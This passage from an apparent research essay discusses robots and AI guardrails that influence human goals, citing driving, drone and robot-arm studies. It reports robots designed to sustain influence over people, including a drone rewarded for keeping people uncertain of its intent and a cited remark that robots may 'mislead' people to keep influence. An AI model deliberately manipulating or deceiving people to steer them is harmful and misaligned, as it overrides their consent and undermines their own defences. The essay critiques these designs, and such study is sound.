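No published controller appears to treat a change in a person's goal as a failure, though the closest work widens the failure set in other ways. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a controller that learns its failure set from an annotator's labels on the robot's observations. This suits failures that are easy to see but hard to express as a formula. A goal change is hard to label this way because a picture of someone holding B doesn't show that they would have taken A if the arm had stayed still.

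*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a safety filter that assists racing drivers while changing their actions as little as possible. This limits how far the system overrides the driver's commands, but the filter has no explicit model of the driver's intent, so it cannot directly represent a change of goal.

### From robot arms to assistants

Pandya's October 2025 thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, places SLIDE in a larger research programme. Pandya distinguishes between influence on a person's actions, goals and strategies, and aims for robots to influence people "intentionally and positively". The thesis covers single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future work.

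Its last part extends the method to language models. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that predicts whether an AI system's output will lead to harm and, if so, replaces it with a safer one. The researchers tested it in simulated driving and online shopping. In one driving test, the AI only advised a human driver, so it could prevent a crash only by influencing what the driver did next.

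The failure set here consists of outcomes, such as a crash or a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. It covers more than contact, including harm that occurs many steps later, but it leaves out the user's goals. For example, it would not include an assistant talking someone out of a purchase they wanted and could afford.

Such controllers also have the weakest safety guarantees when their influence is strongest. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studied a related controller in a simulation of a car and a person crossing a road, counting collisions and leaving the road as failures. Hu ran 20,000 encounters that began in states where the car's inference looked reliable. The car failed in 107 of them, and its inference about the person was wrong in 101 of those failures.

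From these runs, Hu certified that the car would stay safe in at least 99.21% of such encounters. The certificate assumes that the controller's actions don't change the overall pattern of encounters. Hu notes that this assumption may not hold when the robot substantially influences the other party, and a robot like SLIDE's is meant to influence the other party.

### Why influence fades

A person who works beside the same robot arm every day learns what it does. Sagheb and colleagues tested how long deliberate influence lasts. Their definition of influence requires the robot to gain from it. Their robot was a simulated car that tried to slow human drivers down. It planned using a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and assumes that the other will choose its own best response.

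Forty-five people chose online whether to yield to the car or pass it, and ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 36 times, spread over a highway, an intersection and a roundabout, and earned points for making progress along the road. In the last encounters, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first, and the drivers got significantly further. The drivers had already practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so improved driving skill probably explains little of the change.

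The exception was the roundabout, where the online participants rarely yielded even at the start. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they had the right of way.

This is good evidence that people learn to resist a robot's influence on their speed and on whether they yield. It is not evidence about their goals, because nobody changed their destination.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that the robot's influence faded because its model of people was fixed. It expected a driver to brake at the thirtieth merge just as at the first. Their own model has three parts:

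- the person's action depends on the situation and their current strategy, z;
- z changes in response to what the robot does, according to the person's rules, φ;
- φ itself changes over repeated encounters.

At the table, z might be "leave A when the arm comes near", and the rule φ might be "go back to taking A if the arm gave way last time". If the arm often bluffs and then retreats, the person may replace this rule with a simpler one, which is to ignore the arm.

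The robot can't observe z or φ, so it keeps a belief about both and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward over all encounters. An exact solution is rarely practical, so the researchers used approximations that sample possible futures. Earlier methods are special cases in which φ never changes.

Planning ahead can make a robot use its influence more sparingly. In one simulation, the human driver became more assertive if the robot car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. A car that plans for this can keep influencing the driver by limiting itself to three merges in any six encounters. The limit serves only to preserve the car's influence, not to benefit the driver.

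In the simulation closest to the mug example, a robot arm and a person each reached for one of three objects, and the robot earned a reward when both reached for the same one. Fifty simulated people each met the robot 100 times and followed rules such as taking the object to the left of their last choice. The robot with the long-term model got them to choose the object nearest to itself significantly more often than a robot that learned only their short-term pattern. Sagheb and colleagues didn't repeat this with real people.

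### Keeping influence over real people

Sagheb and colleagues tested the long-term model on 20 real drivers, again with a simulated car. Each drove alongside three versions of the robot car, 60 times each. One version used the Stackelberg game, one added random noise to it, and one used the long-term model.

All three slowed people down or made them yield at first, but only the long-term version still did so at the end. People made significantly less progress beside it in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway. Participants found it harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more.

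In another study, 11 people walked across a room to fetch blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. One version of the drone used the Stackelberg game and always gave way at the same distance. The other earned extra reward for keeping the person uncertain about its goal. In practice, it switched at random between giving way only at close range and doing so from further off. Over 25 encounters with each version, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up.

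Sagheb and colleagues take this as a sign that the unpredictable drone kept its influence. The time a drone spends backing up is an imperfect measure of influence, because it depends on the drone's own rule as well as on what people do. A drone that sometimes waits until someone is very close before giving way may reverse less even if people walk as before. The fading of influence was also less clear here than on the road. The predictable drone reversed more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

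The paper describes its aim as regulating influence, which in the experiments meant keeping influence up rather than restraining it. No robot had a limit on how much it could affect people, and none tried to reduce its effect. The same model could support a limit if designers built one into the robot's reward, since a robot that predicts how people will adapt could also predict when they are losing a habit or preference they would want to keep.

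### The person has not agreed to it

The strongest human-subject evidence for steering comes from the diamond-collecting game described earlier, where people liked the conditional robot best. That robot deliberately led people only when they seemed undecided, so the result supports helping undecided people coordinate. It is much weaker evidence for changing the goal of someone who has already chosen.

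One objection to deliberate influence is that the person hasn't consented to it. People also influence each other without consent, as when someone reaches quickly for the last good mug at breakfast, but the others at the table can complain or be quicker the next day. A robot's influence fades partly because people defend themselves in similar ways. A robot that models how people adapt so that it can keep steering them undermines their main protection.

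It also matters who gains from the influence. The car in the driving studies earned more reward as the human driver slowed down, while the driver earned points for speed. If a driver is speeding, the safety of other people is a good reason to slow the driver down without consent, as a speed bump does. There was no such reason for getting people to yield to the drone, since the aim was to let it cross the room sooner.

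The robot could ask for permission, as some of the robots described earlier ask for help. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* argues that this is often impractical because questions interrupt people, can be hard for some of them to answer, and leave details open even when the answer is clear. Someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether they want it made with milk or water. These are good reasons not to ask about every reach, but the robot could still ask once, before the work begins. A worker could agree, for example, that the arm takes from tray A first whenever the line is running late.

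People can agree to a robot's influence in advance only if they can understand its behaviour. SLIDE could probably meet this condition, because it influences people by showing them where the arm is going. Someone who knows that the arm is meant to make them take the other mug may still find that convenient. The unpredictable drone is harder to defend, because its influence depends on keeping people from understanding it. In the earlier conference paper, Sagheb and colleagues write that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions, but that robots may "mislead" people to maintain influence.

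*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues instead for a robot that tries to protect people's ability to reach their own goals, whatever these are. In simple theoretical models, such a robot would make binding commitments about its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. A robot arm that always gives way to a hand already reaching for A would be easy to plan around. It would also lose most of its power to divert people from A, but that is a drawback only if the robot had a good reason to take the mug.

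The 0.6 seconds that SLIDE saves could be worthwhile on an assembly line with identical parts, where a worker has agreed to the rule and can see what the arm is doing, but they are a poor reason to change what someone eats for dinner. In the failure function, τ could be fairly large for the assembly line and should be close to zero for the meal, unless the person eating chooses to raise it.
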